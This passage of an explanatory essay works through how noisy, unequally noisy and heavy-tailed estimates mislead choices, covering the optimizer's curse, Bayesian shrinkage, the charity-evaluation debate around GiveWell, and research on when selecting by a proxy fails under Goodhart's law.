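A forecast of $20 million then justifies a price of at most $15 million, and the same discount applies to the value of the forecasts. The highest of ten forecasts averages $20.9 million, so choosing that project appears to gain $10.9 million over a random pick. The chosen project is really worth $15.4 million on average, so the ten forecasts together are worth $5.4 million. Searching 100 projects instead of ten would raise the highest forecast by another $6.9 million on average, but the chosen project's true value by only $3.4 million.

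An inflated forecast can also lead the manager to build the best project on too large a scale. Suppose the leading project can open at any number of sites. Each site has a forecast income of $20 million and an expected income of $15 million, and opening x sites costs x²/2 million dollars because good locations run out. A manager who trusts the forecast opens 20 sites and makes an average profit of $100 million. Opening 15 sites would give the highest average profit, $112.5 million. If the expected income were less than half the forecast, a manager who trusted the forecast would lose money on average, even with the best project available.

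Noisier forecasts usually justify smaller stakes. Vaeth proves that when the noise and the prior are both symmetric and log-concave, increasing the scale of the noise moves the posterior mean away from the estimate and towards the prior mean. Symmetry matters for this result, although the order of the options does not depend on it. In the example where 90% of projects are worth nothing, the prior mean is $1 million. With normal noise, a forecast of $3 million lowers the expected value to about $0.5 million, because such a forecast is more typical of a worthless project than of a good one. Moving each forecast part of the way to the prior mean would therefore rank the projects correctly but misstate their expected values.

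The correction also affects whether to measure again before choosing. Suppose the two leading forecasts are $20 million and $18 million. If the noise has a standard deviation of $5 million, the posterior means are $15 million and $14 million, each with a posterior standard deviation of about $3.5 million. A study that revealed the leader's true value would let the manager switch to the runner-up if that value were below $14 million. The study would be worth $0.97 million on average, as would an equally good study of the runner-up. If the noise standard deviation were $10 million, the posterior means would be only $0.4 million apart and the study would be worth $1.6 million. At a noise standard deviation of $1 million, the study would be worth about $9,000.

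An imperfect study would make one estimate more precise than the others. The noise would no longer be equal, so the manager would have to compare posterior means instead of forecasts.

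## Unequal noise can make a lower estimate the better choice

Suppose the manager knows one project's market well and another's hardly at all. The two forecasts then have different amounts of noise and different shrinkage factors, so the project with the lower forecast can have the higher posterior mean.

For example, two options might share a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. One has an estimate of 4 with a noise standard deviation of 3. The other has an estimate of 1 with a noise standard deviation of 1.

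- For the estimate of 4, the shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 and the posterior mean is 0.4.
- For the estimate of 1, the shrinkage factor is 1/(1 + 1) = 0.5 and the posterior mean is 0.5.

If the manager's projects have a prior mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $5 million, these estimates correspond to forecasts of $30 million and $15 million. They shrink to $12 million and $12.5 million, so the manager should fund the project with the $15 million forecast. The noisier forecast would have to be five times as far above the prior mean as the other for both to shrink to the same value.

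When an option's estimate is below the prior mean, more noise raises its shrunken estimate. An estimate of −1 shrinks to −0.5 if the noise is 1 but to −0.1 if the noise is 3. A noisy estimate is weak evidence whether it is high or low, so a poorly measured option that looks bad is probably not as bad as it looks.

### The worst-measured options come first

Ranking options by their raw estimates tends to favor those with the noisiest measurements. Suppose 2,000 options share a prior with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for half of them and 3 for the rest. The estimates then have a standard deviation of 1.41 in the well-measured half and 3.16 in the other, so the ten highest will almost certainly all come from the poorly measured half. Ranking by posterior mean instead would almost certainly fill the top ten with well-measured options.

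| Ten options chosen by | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest raw estimates | 8.4 | **0.8** |
| Highest posterior means | 3.7 | **1.9** |

With equal noise, the correction improved the forecast but did not change which option was chosen. Here it does change the choice, which more than doubles the average true value of the chosen options.

The best choice can come from the well-measured half even if its options are worse on average. Suppose the poorly measured options have a prior mean of 1 instead of zero, so that a typical one is better than 84% of the well-measured ones. The highest posterior mean would still average only about 2.0 in the poorly measured half, compared with 2.3 in the well-measured half, because noise makes it hard to identify the exceptional options.

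*Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) lists two common results of unequal noise. Small units, whose averages depend on fewer people, take both the highest and lowest places in a ranking, and a fixed pass mark admits too many members of a group with noisier scores. With a pass mark of 2 in the example above, 26% of the poorly measured options pass, compared with 8% of the well-measured ones. The poorly measured options that pass have an average true value of 0.4, and the well-measured ones that pass average 1.3.

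### A known alternative has no noise

The chooser may already know the value of an option, such as an existing supplier, a familiar treatment or the manager's $16 million lease. Such an option has zero noise and a shrinkage factor of 1, so its estimate stays the same while the others shrink.

Anyone who compares raw estimates will therefore neglect the option whose value is known precisely. Arbuzov calculates that if ten bidders compete for one prize and each bids their full estimate of its value, a bidder who knows the exact value wins only about one time in 500, because all nine rivals have to underestimate it. The same calculation applies when one of ten equally good options has a known value, since its estimate is the highest only if the other nine are all too low.

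To beat a known alternative worth A, a project with prior mean m and shrinkage factor k needs a forecast above m + (A − m)/k. With a prior mean of $10 million and a prior standard deviation of $5 million, the manager should give up the $16 million lease only for these forecasts:

- above $22 million, if the noise standard deviation is $5 million;
- above $70 million, if the noise standard deviation is $15 million.

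But if the lease were worth only $8 million, less than the average project, a forecast of $6 million would be enough to justify choosing the project at the lower noise level. At the higher noise level, the project would be the better choice unless its forecast was below −$10 million. Rasmusen's advice about innovations likewise applies only if the known alternative is better than the average project.

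### When nobody knows which estimates are noisy

Decision makers often know that some estimates are noisier than others, but not which ones. Suppose a health department has trial results for many treatments, whose true effects have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half the trials and 3 in the other half, but the department cannot tell which trials are which.

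1. If the noise is 1, results have a variance of 2, and a treatment with the result V has a posterior mean of V/2. If the noise is 3, results have a variance of 10 and the posterior mean is V/10.
2. The two noise levels are equally common, so the odds that a result V came from an accurate trial are the ratio of two normal densities, one with variance 2 and the other with variance 10. This ratio is √5 × exp(−V²/5).
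3. If r is the corresponding probability, the treatment's expected true value is rV/2 + (1 − r)V/10.

| Trial result | Chance that the trial was accurate | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.36 |
| 2.5 | 39% | **0.64** |
| 3.5 | 16% | 0.58 |
| 4.5 | 4% | **0.52** |
| 6 | 0.2% | 0.60 |
| 8 | almost zero | 0.80 |

The treatment's expected value peaks at a trial result of 2.6, then falls until the result reaches about 4.5. If the department knew how accurate the trial was, a higher result would raise the expected value. Without that knowledge, a higher result in this range also makes it much more likely that the trial was one of the noisy ones, which lowers the expected value overall. Beyond about 4.5, the department is already almost certain that the trial was noisy, so the expected value rises again by 0.1 for each extra unit. It doesn't return to its level at 2.6 until the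 result reaches about 6.4.

The prior is the same for every treatment, and as far as the department can tell, the noise is too. The equal-noise theorem still fails, because mixing accurate and inaccurate trials gives an error distribution that is not log-concave.

Whether the dip affects the decision depends partly on the number of trials. With 20 trials, half of them noisy, the highest result averages about 5 and often has a lower expected true value than a result of 2.5. With 2,000 trials, the highest result averages about 10, which is far enough past the dip to be the best choice again. Finding out how a trial was run can also help a great deal. A treatment with a result of 4.5 has an expected true value of 2.25 if the trial was accurate and 0.45 if it was not.

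The final rise depends on the assumption that no trial has a noise level above 3. Suppose instead that noise levels follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed), with about two thirds of trials between 1 and 3, a sixth below and a sixth above. The expected true value then peaks at about 0.67, for a result near 3.5. It falls to 0.59 for a result of 6 and 0.47 for a result of 10, and it never rises again, because a more extreme result now suggests a still noisier trial. Since the peak is below 0.7, the department would have no reason to give up a treatment it knew to be worth 0.7, whatever the trial result.

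### Why the most successful may not be the ablest

Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu found a similar reversal in a 2012 study of success. The Doctor Will See You Now, a health website, describes their simulation of five million players in a game of 50 rounds, each ending in success or failure. Every player had a random level of skill and a random level of dependence, which was how much one result affected the chance of success in the next round. Players just below the top were often more skilled than those at the very top.

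A score is noisier when each result depends strongly on the previous one, because early luck lasts. Suppose a player repeats the previous result 90% of the time and otherwise succeeds with a probability equal to the player's skill. A player with a skill of 0.5 then has a 4% chance of 50 successes in a row, compared with 0.5% for a player with a skill of 0.9 whose rounds are independent. A perfect score therefore suggests strong dependence more than great skill, while a slightly lower score is more likely to come from a skilled player whose rounds were independent.

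Liu and Tsay (2023) explain in *A normative theory of luck* that the reversal occurs when people differ less in merit than in how strongly their circumstances reinforce early success. Luck alone does not always produce it. In *When More Selection Is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated an industry of 50 firms that differed in skill and in lasting luck, and replaced the worst tenth in every period. The share of skilled firms kept rising when luck had the same normal distribution for every firm, but a heavy-tailed distribution gave a different result.

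Liu and Tsay describe data that fit the idea, from 8,297 acts in the American Billboard charts between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than 40 to 45 on average. Acts that peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. Chart positions are a rough measure of talent, but the top acts' larger fall is more striking because lingering fame should have helped them. Another study found that the very highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. This is weaker evidence because high earnings also depend on other abilities.

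The model's pattern is different when reinforcement is strong and equal for everyone. Liu and Tsay simulated 1,000 academics who each cited one of ten papers, preferring good papers and papers that others had already cited. When the preference for already-cited papers was strong, quality rose with citations, fell in the middle of the range and rose again at the top, because mediocre papers could reach the middle by early luck but only good ones reached the top.

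Liu and Tsay developed this model to explain a survey in which academics compared pairs of well-known papers. Citations and votes were positively correlated overall, at 0.44 in management and 0.37 in psychology. In management, however, the votes dipped for papers with about 250 to 400 citations. The survey covered only 64 papers in each field, most of them among the most cited in their journals, and they accept that the choice of papers or participants could have produced the dip.

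People can also make their own results noisier on purpose, and a weak candidate who would probably lose an ordinary contest has a reason to do so. *Too Good To Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2022) models an employer who sees a noisy signal of someone's quality and decides whether to keep them, when that person can change the amount of noise. In equilibrium, the employer keeps people whose signals fall within an intermediate range and rejects those whose signals are extremely high or low.

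A calculation shows why the employer might do this. Suppose good and bad workers are equally common. Good workers produce signals with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while bad workers gamble and produce signals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. A worker with a signal of 2 has a 69% chance of being good, but a worker with a signal of 5 has only a 0.4% chance.

### Charities with enormous estimates

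The best-known practical use of the argument about unequal noise is in choosing charities. In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, co-founder Holden Karnofsky objected to donors who multiplied together several rough guesses, called the result unbiased and gave to whichever charity had the highest figure. GiveWell generally preferred strong evidence that a donation would do a lot of good to weak evidence that it would do far more. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's post as a proposed solution to the optimizer's curse, although the post does not mention the curse directly.

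Karnofsky begins with two restaurants, one averaging 4.75 stars from 200 reviews and the other 5 stars from three. Most people would trust the first average more. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, adjusted for small numbers of reviews by giving each beer ten imaginary ones at the site's average rating of 3.66. Adding the same ten reviews to each restaurant gives 4.70 for the one with 200 reviews and 3.97 for the one with three.

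Adding imaginary reviews is equivalent to applying the shrinkage formula. If one review has noise variance σ² and restaurants have prior variance τ², the average of v reviews has noise variance σ²/v. The shrinkage factor is then v/(v + σ²/τ²), so the right number of imaginary reviews is σ²/τ². BeerAdvocate gave no reason for choosing ten, and Karnofsky recalled that its rankings changed dramatically when it lowered the number. The order of the two restaurants is less sensitive to this choice, because the newer one would lead only if the number were below about 0.7.

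#### Claims that grow with their own errors

Karnofsky then applied the formula to "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an enormous number of people if refused. Someone who multiplies that number by even a tiny probability may feel obliged to pay. Karnofsky assumed a prior with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a claimed value of X whose error had a standard deviation of X. The shrinkage factor is therefore 1/(1 + X²), and the posterior mean is X/(1 + X²).

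| Claimed value | Posterior mean | Claimed value × 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 100 |

The last column represents a donor who assumes a 99.99% chance that the claim is worthless. A large enough claim outweighs even this seemingly very cautious assumption. Under Karnofsky's formula, claims above 1 become less persuasive as they grow.

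This result assumes that the error grows in proportion to the claim. If the error had a standard deviation of 10 regardless of the claim's size, the shrinkage factor would always be 1/101, and a claim of 1,000 would still give an estimate of 9.9. The assumption is reasonable for a stranger's threat, because the stranger can name a large number as easily as a small one. It is less obviously right for a charity whose estimate is high because a cheap drug treats a common disease.

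#### The replies

The philosopher Toby Ord, replying for Giving What We Can, which also recommended charities, agreed that donors should shrink estimates towards a prior, and shrink them further when the evidence is weaker. But he thought Karnofsky had treated two questions as one: whether to choose the option with the highest expected value, and how to calculate that value. Karnofsky's argument affects only the calculation. A donor who follows it still picks the charity with the highest posterior mean, and prefers good evidence only because a high estimate shrinks less when the evidence for it is strong.

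Karnofsky doubted that Giving What We Can applied the correction in practice. Its ranking of charities seemed to follow the published cost-effectiveness estimates for their treatments exactly, with little analysis of the errors in those estimates. Ord agreed that the estimates played a dominant role and wanted to know more about their accuracy. He also argued that a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for cases like Pascal's mugging, an objection that matters most for extremely large estimates.

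Another commenter, David Barry, traced the disagreement to different assumptions about how much charities vary in cost-effectiveness. Barry started from an estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by parasitic worms, saves a life for about $100, and assumed that this was among the best 5% of results. If the middle 95% of charities span a factor of 10,000 in cost-effectiveness, the prior estimate for a typical charity is about $4,500 per life saved. If they span a factor of ten, it is about $260. Barry thought GiveWell's view was closer to the first assumption and Giving What We Can's to the second.

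These figures describe a charity before the donor considers the charity's estimate. A wider prior makes the typical charity worse in Barry's calculation, but it also raises the shrinkage factor, so the donor gives the $100 estimate more weight. If the estimate's error has a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about three on a logarithmic scale, the two effects balance and both priors give about $210 per life. If the standard deviation is equivalent to a factor of ten, the wide prior gives about $670 and the narrow one about $240.

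Dario Amodei, who had worked out the mathematics for GiveWell, understood Karnofsky to be making a more practical point, that even if maximizing expected value is the right goal, explicit calculations are usually too hard to do well, and intuition and rules of thumb tend to be more reliable. The shrinkage formula does not establish this. A donor would need evidence that intuitive judgments have smaller errors than explicit estimates, or that people can combine the two successfully.

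### Harder to measure does not always mean worse

The shrinkage factor depends on the noise relative to the prior standard deviation, and options that are hard to measure may also differ more in true value. A chooser therefore shouldn't avoid such options as a general rule. For example, new drugs are harder to evaluate than new packaging for old ones, but the best new drug may also be much further above the average.

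The option with an estimate of 4 and a noise standard deviation of 3 would be the better choice if options of its kind had a prior standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. The shrinkage factor would then be 9/(9 + 9) = 0.5, so the estimate would shrink only to 2.0, compared with a posterior mean of 0.5 for the well-measured option.

A much smaller difference would reverse the original ranking. The noisy option ranks higher once its prior standard deviation exceeds about 1.13. In the example with 2,000 options, the poorly measured half becomes as good a place to look for the best option once its true values vary about 1.5 times as much as the other half's.

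The prior mean matters too. If the hard-to-measure options have a prior standard deviation of 3 but a mean of −3, because most of them do harm, the estimate of 4 shrinks to 0.5 and the two options tie. A chooser therefore needs to know how good such options are on average and how much they vary.

Karnofsky thought that a prior for the value of one's actions should probably have a high variance, but could still matter a lot when the estimate was even more uncertain. He was also sceptical of charities in general because closer study of an estimate usually uncovered unwarranted optimism. That experience is hard to interpret because an evaluator is likely to study the charities with the highest estimates most closely, and the optimizer's curse alone would make those estimates fall.

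An option can also be very uncertain without having a noisy estimate. Suppose a project will earn exactly $12 million from a signed contract, plus a gain or loss on land that averages zero and has a standard deviation of $15 million. The manager knows nothing more about the land and forecasts $12 million. The forecast could be far off, but it is already the posterior mean, so shrinking it would make it worse. Random error inflates high forecasts, but leaving out an unknown effect that averages zero does not. Calibrated forecasts like this one vary less than the true values, while unbiased forecasts with noise vary more than the true values.

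Many estimates for ambitious projects include rough guesses and omit distant effects. The guesses need shrinkage, but the omitted effects need it only if the chooser has reason to think they are good or bad on average. The width of a project's range of possible outcomes is therefore not enough to determine how far to lower its estimate.

A noisy option that ranks second may still be the one to investigate. In the original pair, the noisy option has a posterior mean of 0.4 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.95, while the well-measured one has a posterior mean of 0.5 and a posterior standard deviation of 0.71. Learning the noisy option's true value before choosing would improve the outcome by 0.33 on average, compared with 0.23 for the well-measured option. If further measurement takes little time or money, the chooser should study the noisy option before rejecting it.

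## Heavy-tailed errors make extreme estimates suspect

Even if every estimate has the same noise distribution, the option with the highest estimate can be a poor choice. The proof that that option has the highest posterior mean requires log-concave noise, such as normal noise. Heavy-tailed noise is never log-concave, and it can make a very high estimate almost worthless as evidence.

### Light and heavy tails

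A distribution is light-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls faster than exponentially, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly than any exponential. Normal distributions and distributions with a limited range are light-tailed. Log-normal distributions are heavy-tailed, as are power laws, in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x raised to some power. Exponential and Laplace distributions lie on the border.

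The Student-t distribution looks like a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails, which get heavier as a parameter called the degrees of freedom gets smaller. With three degrees of freedom, the chance of a very large error falls by a factor of about eight each time the size of the error doubles.

Among normal errors larger than 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1% are larger than 5. Among errors larger than 4 from a standard Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, 55% are larger than 5. For this Student-t distribution, the share of errors larger than x that are also larger than x + 1 approaches 100% as x grows, so a huge error could easily have been a little larger.

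The tails also determine how a very high estimate probably arose. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and normal, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimate is 8. A true value of 4 with an error of 4 is about nine million times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 8, because under a normal distribution a single deviation of 8 is much rarer than two independent deviations of 4.

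*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) contrasts this with heavy-tailed distributions whose densities are proportional to exp(−√|x|). For an estimate of 8, the even split is then only a third as likely as a single deviation of 8. For an estimate of 100, it is about 60 times less likely than a single deviation of 100. With these distributions, a very high estimate almost always comes from either a huge true value or a huge error.

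If the true value and the error have the same distribution with a mean of zero, the posterior mean is half the estimate, however heavy the tails. An estimate of 20 therefore has a posterior mean of 10. With the normal distributions above, the true value is probably between 9 and 11. With heavy tails, it is probably close to either 0 or 20, and even a rough second measurement could show which.

### Rejecting an outlier

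Statisticians studied this problem long before anyone connected it with Goodhart's law. *Bayesian Robustness Modeling Using Regularly Varying Distributions* (Andrade and O'Hagan, 2006) traces it to Bruno de Finetti, who observed in 1961 that Bayesian inference can disregard an observation that conflicts too strongly with everything else. In 1973 Dawid, who later described the selection paradox, worked out when this happens. In 1979 O'Hagan gave conditions that were easier to check.

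Andrade and O'Hagan simplified the conditions further for noise with power-law tails. If the noise density is smooth and falls steadily in its tails, and the prior has sufficiently lighter tails, the posterior approaches the prior as the estimate goes to infinity. An extreme enough estimate therefore leaves the chooser's beliefs almost unchanged.

This happens because, with heavy-tailed errors, an extreme estimate is not much more likely under one plausible true value than under another. Suppose the estimate is 20 and the noise has a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 1, which gives it a standard deviation of 1.73. A true value of 2 requires an error of 18, and a true value of 0 requires an error of 20. The smaller error is only 1.5 times as likely, so the estimate is weak evidence for a true value of 2 over 0. With normal noise of the same standard deviation,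 the smaller error would be about 320,000 times as likely. If the estimate were 200, the Student-t ratio for the same two true values would fall to 1.04.

#### The most convincing estimate

If the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, and the noise is independent, the posterior mean is −τ² times the slope of the logarithm of the density of the estimates. This formula is similar to Tweedie's and holds for any noise distribution. For a very high estimate V, the noise determines that density. If the noise has a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, the density is roughly proportional to 1/V⁴, so the posterior mean is roughly 4τ²/V, which falls as V rises.

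The table compares the results for the Student-t noise above with those for normal noise of the same standard deviation, using a prior standard deviation of 1.

| Estimate | Expected true value, Student-t noise | Expected true value, normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 3.3 | **1.01** | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 2.50 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 5.00 |

The expected value is highest when the estimate is about 3.3, and an estimate of 5 gives no higher an expected value than an estimate of 2. Suppose the manager's projects have a prior mean of $10 million and a standard deviation of $5 million, and the noise has a scale of $5 million. The expected value then peaks at $15.1 million, when the forecast is about $26.5 million. A forecast of $60 million gives an expected value of only $12 million.

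Modest estimates are more credible under Student-t noise than under normal noise with the same standard deviation, because a few enormous errors account for much of the Student-t variance and most of the errors are fairly small. A manager who reacted to heavy tails by shrinking every forecast more strongly would therefore shrink the modest ones too much.

*Conflicting information and location parameter inference* (Desgagné and Angers, 2007) describes the same rise and fall for any number of observations. An outlier's influence usually increases with its distance from the other observations up to some threshold, then gradually fades to zero.

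The fall matters more when there are many options, because the largest errors tend to be larger. The next table shows the average true value of the option with the highest estimate.

| Number of options | Student-t noise | Normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | 1.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.16 | 1.93 |

Searching more options always helps when the noise is normal, but with Student-t noise, choosing the highest of 1,000 estimates gives a worse result on average than choosing the highest of ten. The larger search is still useful if the chooser ranks options by posterior mean, because several of the 1,000 will almost certainly have estimates close to 3.3, and choosing one of those gives an expected true value of about 1.01.

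In this case, choosing a less extreme option is better, but the chooser needs to know roughly where the peak is. Picking at random from the top ten of 1,000 options would mostly give ones with estimates well above 3.3.

#### Getting a second opinion

Desgagné and Angers treat the prior as one more source of information, which can also be an outlier. If the prior has heavier tails than the noise, the chooser trusts the estimate when it conflicts with the prior. If the prior and all the estimates have equally heavy tails, the conclusion follows the majority of them. Two analysts who independently report the same astonishing forecast can therefore outweigh a prior that one analyst could not. Their agreement would mean much less if they shared a faulty assumption, because their errors would not be independent.

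If the prior is normal and the noise has power-law tails, no fixed number of agreeing estimates can overcome the prior once they are extreme enough. Someone with such a prior could dismiss a real breakthrough even after several good studies had confirmed it. O'Hagan and Pericchi caution in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* that the proofs about heavy tails do not yet cover models as complex as those statisticians routinely use.

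### Selecting ever higher scores

Thomas and Kwa asked what happens if someone accepts only options whose estimates are above a threshold t and keeps raising it. They assumed that the true value μ and the error e are independent and that μ has a finite mean. Their two main results depend on the tails:

- **Selection eventually gains nothing** if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a much lighter upper tail. The average true value of the accepted options returns to the average of all options.
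- **Selection gains without limit** if the upper tail of the error is light enough and the true values have no upper limit. The average true value of the accepted options goes to infinity.

The exact conditions are slightly stronger than "heavy" and "light". In the first result, the error must be subexponential, which means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. The true value's tail must also be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t, meaning that tᵖ × P(μ > t)/P(e > t) goes to zero as t grows, for some p greater than 1. In the second result, P(e > t + 1)/P(e > t) must go to zero, which is true of normal and bounded errors, and the true values can have any kind of tail.

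The extra factor of t is needed because an option with a true value of t adds t to the total. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and the threshold is 10,000. If the chance of a true value above t is 1/t³·⁵, only about 1% of the accepted options have true values above the threshold. Those options are worth 14,000 on average, so they raise the average true value of the accepted options by about 140. If the chance of a true value above t is instead 1/t⁵, only one accepted option in 100 million has a true value above the threshold, and such options add about 0.0001 to the average. The true values have lighter tails than the errors in both cases, but selecting options with high estimates stops working only in the second.

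The proof of the first result divides the accepted options by true value:

1. Most have ordinary true values and huge errors. The tail of the error is so flat that an option with a slightly higher true value has almost no advantage in reaching the threshold, so the average in this group is close to the average of all options.
2. Options with fairly large true values and fairly large errors are too rare to matter, because one huge deviation is much more likely than two large ones.
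3. Options with true values near or above the threshold are valuable, but so rare that they add almost nothing to the average.

For the second result, let c be any value. To pass the threshold, an option worth less than c needs an error at least one unit larger than an option worth more than c + 1 does. If the error's tail is light enough, the larger error becomes vanishingly rare compared with the smaller one as the threshold rises, so nearly all the accepted options are worth at least c. Since this holds for every c, their average value grows without bound.

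Thomas and Kwa call the first case "catastrophic Goodhart". When a reader objected that ending up with an average option is hardly a catastrophe, Thomas and Kwa replied that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a machine-learning model loses one skill completely while learning another. If the true value and the error are independent, accepting only options with estimates above a threshold never does worse on average than choosing at random, because for any given error, the threshold excludes only options with low true values.

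Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) extended this work to language models in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They again found that light-tailed errors allow unlimited gains, this time in training that penalizes a model for moving far from its original behaviour.

### How selective to be

The limit theorems do not show when selection starts to do harm. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied the correlation between the proxy and the goal among the options with the highest proxy scores. They call Goodhart's law weak if this correlation falls to around zero and strong if it becomes negative.

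They first took goals spread evenly between 0 and 1, with independent errors:

- With exponential errors, the average goal rises with the threshold and then stays level. Above a certain score, the proxy gives no further information about the goal.
- With power-law errors, the average goal rises and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection. The correlation becomes negative before returning to zero.

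The negative correlation arises because power-law errors exceed a higher threshold by a larger average amount. If the error density is proportional to 1/x⁴, errors above a high threshold t exceed it by t/2 on average. Suppose an option must score at least 10 to pass. An option worth 1 passes if its error is at least 9, and its average score is then 14.5. An option worth 0 passes if its error is at least 10, and its average score is then 15. Among the options that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average.

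From this case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rough rule that the chooser should select at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the goal before selection. With a correlation of 0.9, the chooser would accept at least about the top half, and even with 0.99, at least the top 14%.

These numbers depend on the goal having an upper limit. In one example where both the goal and the error followed power laws and the error had the heavier tail, the decline began only at about the top one in four million. The same rule would have meant stopping at one in 256. When the goal had the heavier tail, the correlation among the top options approached one.

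A correlation near zero between score and goal is also a poor guide to whether stricter selection is worthwhile. When goals and errors are normally distributed, raising the cutoff slowly reduces the correlation to zero among the options that pass, because their scores become very similar. Their average goal value still keeps rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also calculated the average goal for log-normal errors and found that it rose, fell and rose again, though they warn that the numerical calculations may be unreliable. Thomas and Kwa's first theorem covers this case, since a goal between 0 and 1 has no upper tail. The average must therefore eventually return to 0.5, even if the second rise is real.

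### When the error depends on the true value

Independence between errors and true values is a strong assumption. Thomas and Kwa expect ambitious plans to have larger effects and, because they are harder to evaluate, larger errors. If errors depend on the true values, even normally distributed errors can make selection fail.

A comment under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* gives an example in which true values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other options have no error. The estimates are unbiased at every true value, and no error has a heavy tail.

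If every option had the noisy kind of error, the posterior mean would be a fifth of the estimate, so it would keep rising as the estimate rose. Here, middling options can get a high estimate by luck, but options worth more than 1 can get one only by being that good. The posterior mean is 0.87 for an estimate of 2 but only 0.29 for an estimate of 4, because an estimate of 4 is far more likely to come from a middling option with a large error.

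The average true value goes to 1 as the threshold rises, not to zero as the comment suggests, because among the middling options, those worth almost 1 need the smallest errors to reach the threshold. The comment's main point still holds, since the average no longer grows without limit. Measuring the best options perfectly made selection worse, because a lucky error could no longer raise their estimates.

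Dependence between errors and true values can also make strong selection worse than choosing at random. Suppose true values have a Laplace distribution centred on zero. Good options have no error, but an option worth −10 scores either 100 or −120 with equal probability. Its average score is −10, so the estimate is unbiased. If errors grow in the same way for even worse options, those that score at least 100 have an average true value of about −11. Good options almost never score that high, because they would have to be worth at least 100.

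El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a similar result in which the errors average zero and have the same variance at every true value. Worse options have heavier-tailed errors, and the average true value of the selected options goes to minus infinity. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally variable for good and bad options would not reveal this problem.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated an algorithm that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen. The score used to compare versions of the algorithm underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 versions, the score had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. Satisfaction reached 56,539 with the best version, but only 986 with the version that had the highest score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang regard this result as suggestive, since their model was deliberately simple.

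#### Dependence between normal variables

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two kinds of dependence. In one, the goal and the error are jointly normal, with means of zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. The expected goal is then a straight line:

**expected goal = proxy score × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)**

They assume that the goal varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Selection then keeps improving the goal, whatever the covariance.

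Without that assumption, the slope can be negative. For example, if the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 4 and their covariance is −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so a proxy score of 4 gives an expected goal of −1. The proxy is biased in this case, because good options have negative errors on average. The commenter's example shows that joint normality is also essential, since errors can be normal at each true value without being jointly normal with the true value.

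In the other kind of dependence, the goal has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and options with low goals tend to have larger errors. Across all options, the errors follow a power law. As the threshold m rises, the average goal of the accepted options falls towards zero, the worst possible value. This average is roughly 1/m² if the error density is proportional to 1/x³ for errors above 1, and roughly 1/m³ if the density is proportional to 1/x⁴.

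The lighter tail therefore does more damage here, which seems to contradict the other results. This happens because changing the tail in Majka and El-Mhamdi's formula also changes how strongly the error depends on the goal. With the lighter tail, a large error is stronger evidence that the goal is close to zero.

### When the true values have the heavier tails

Extreme estimates deserve much more trust when the true values are heavy-tailed and the noise is light-tailed. Swapping the two distributions in the earlier example gives a Student-t prior with three degrees of freedom and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The part of the estimate previously attributed to the true value is now attributed to the error, and vice versa.

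| Estimate | Expected true value | Share of the estimate kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.17 | 59% |
| 5 | 4.17 | 83% |
| 10 | 9.59 | 96% |
| 20 | 19.80 | 99% |

The noise is log-concave, so the option with the highest estimate also has the highest posterior mean. A chooser who rejected an option estimated at 20 because the estimate looked too good to be true would lose nearly all of that option's value.

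Heavy-tailed true values can also change how a company should search for good ideas. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) studies companies that test new ideas in randomized online experiments. It finds that a company should run a few large, precise experiments if the tails of the ideas' true quality are not too heavy, but should try many ideas in small experiments if the tails are very heavy. The preliminary version, *A/B Testing* (2018), notes that small samples are enough to detect rare, large successes.

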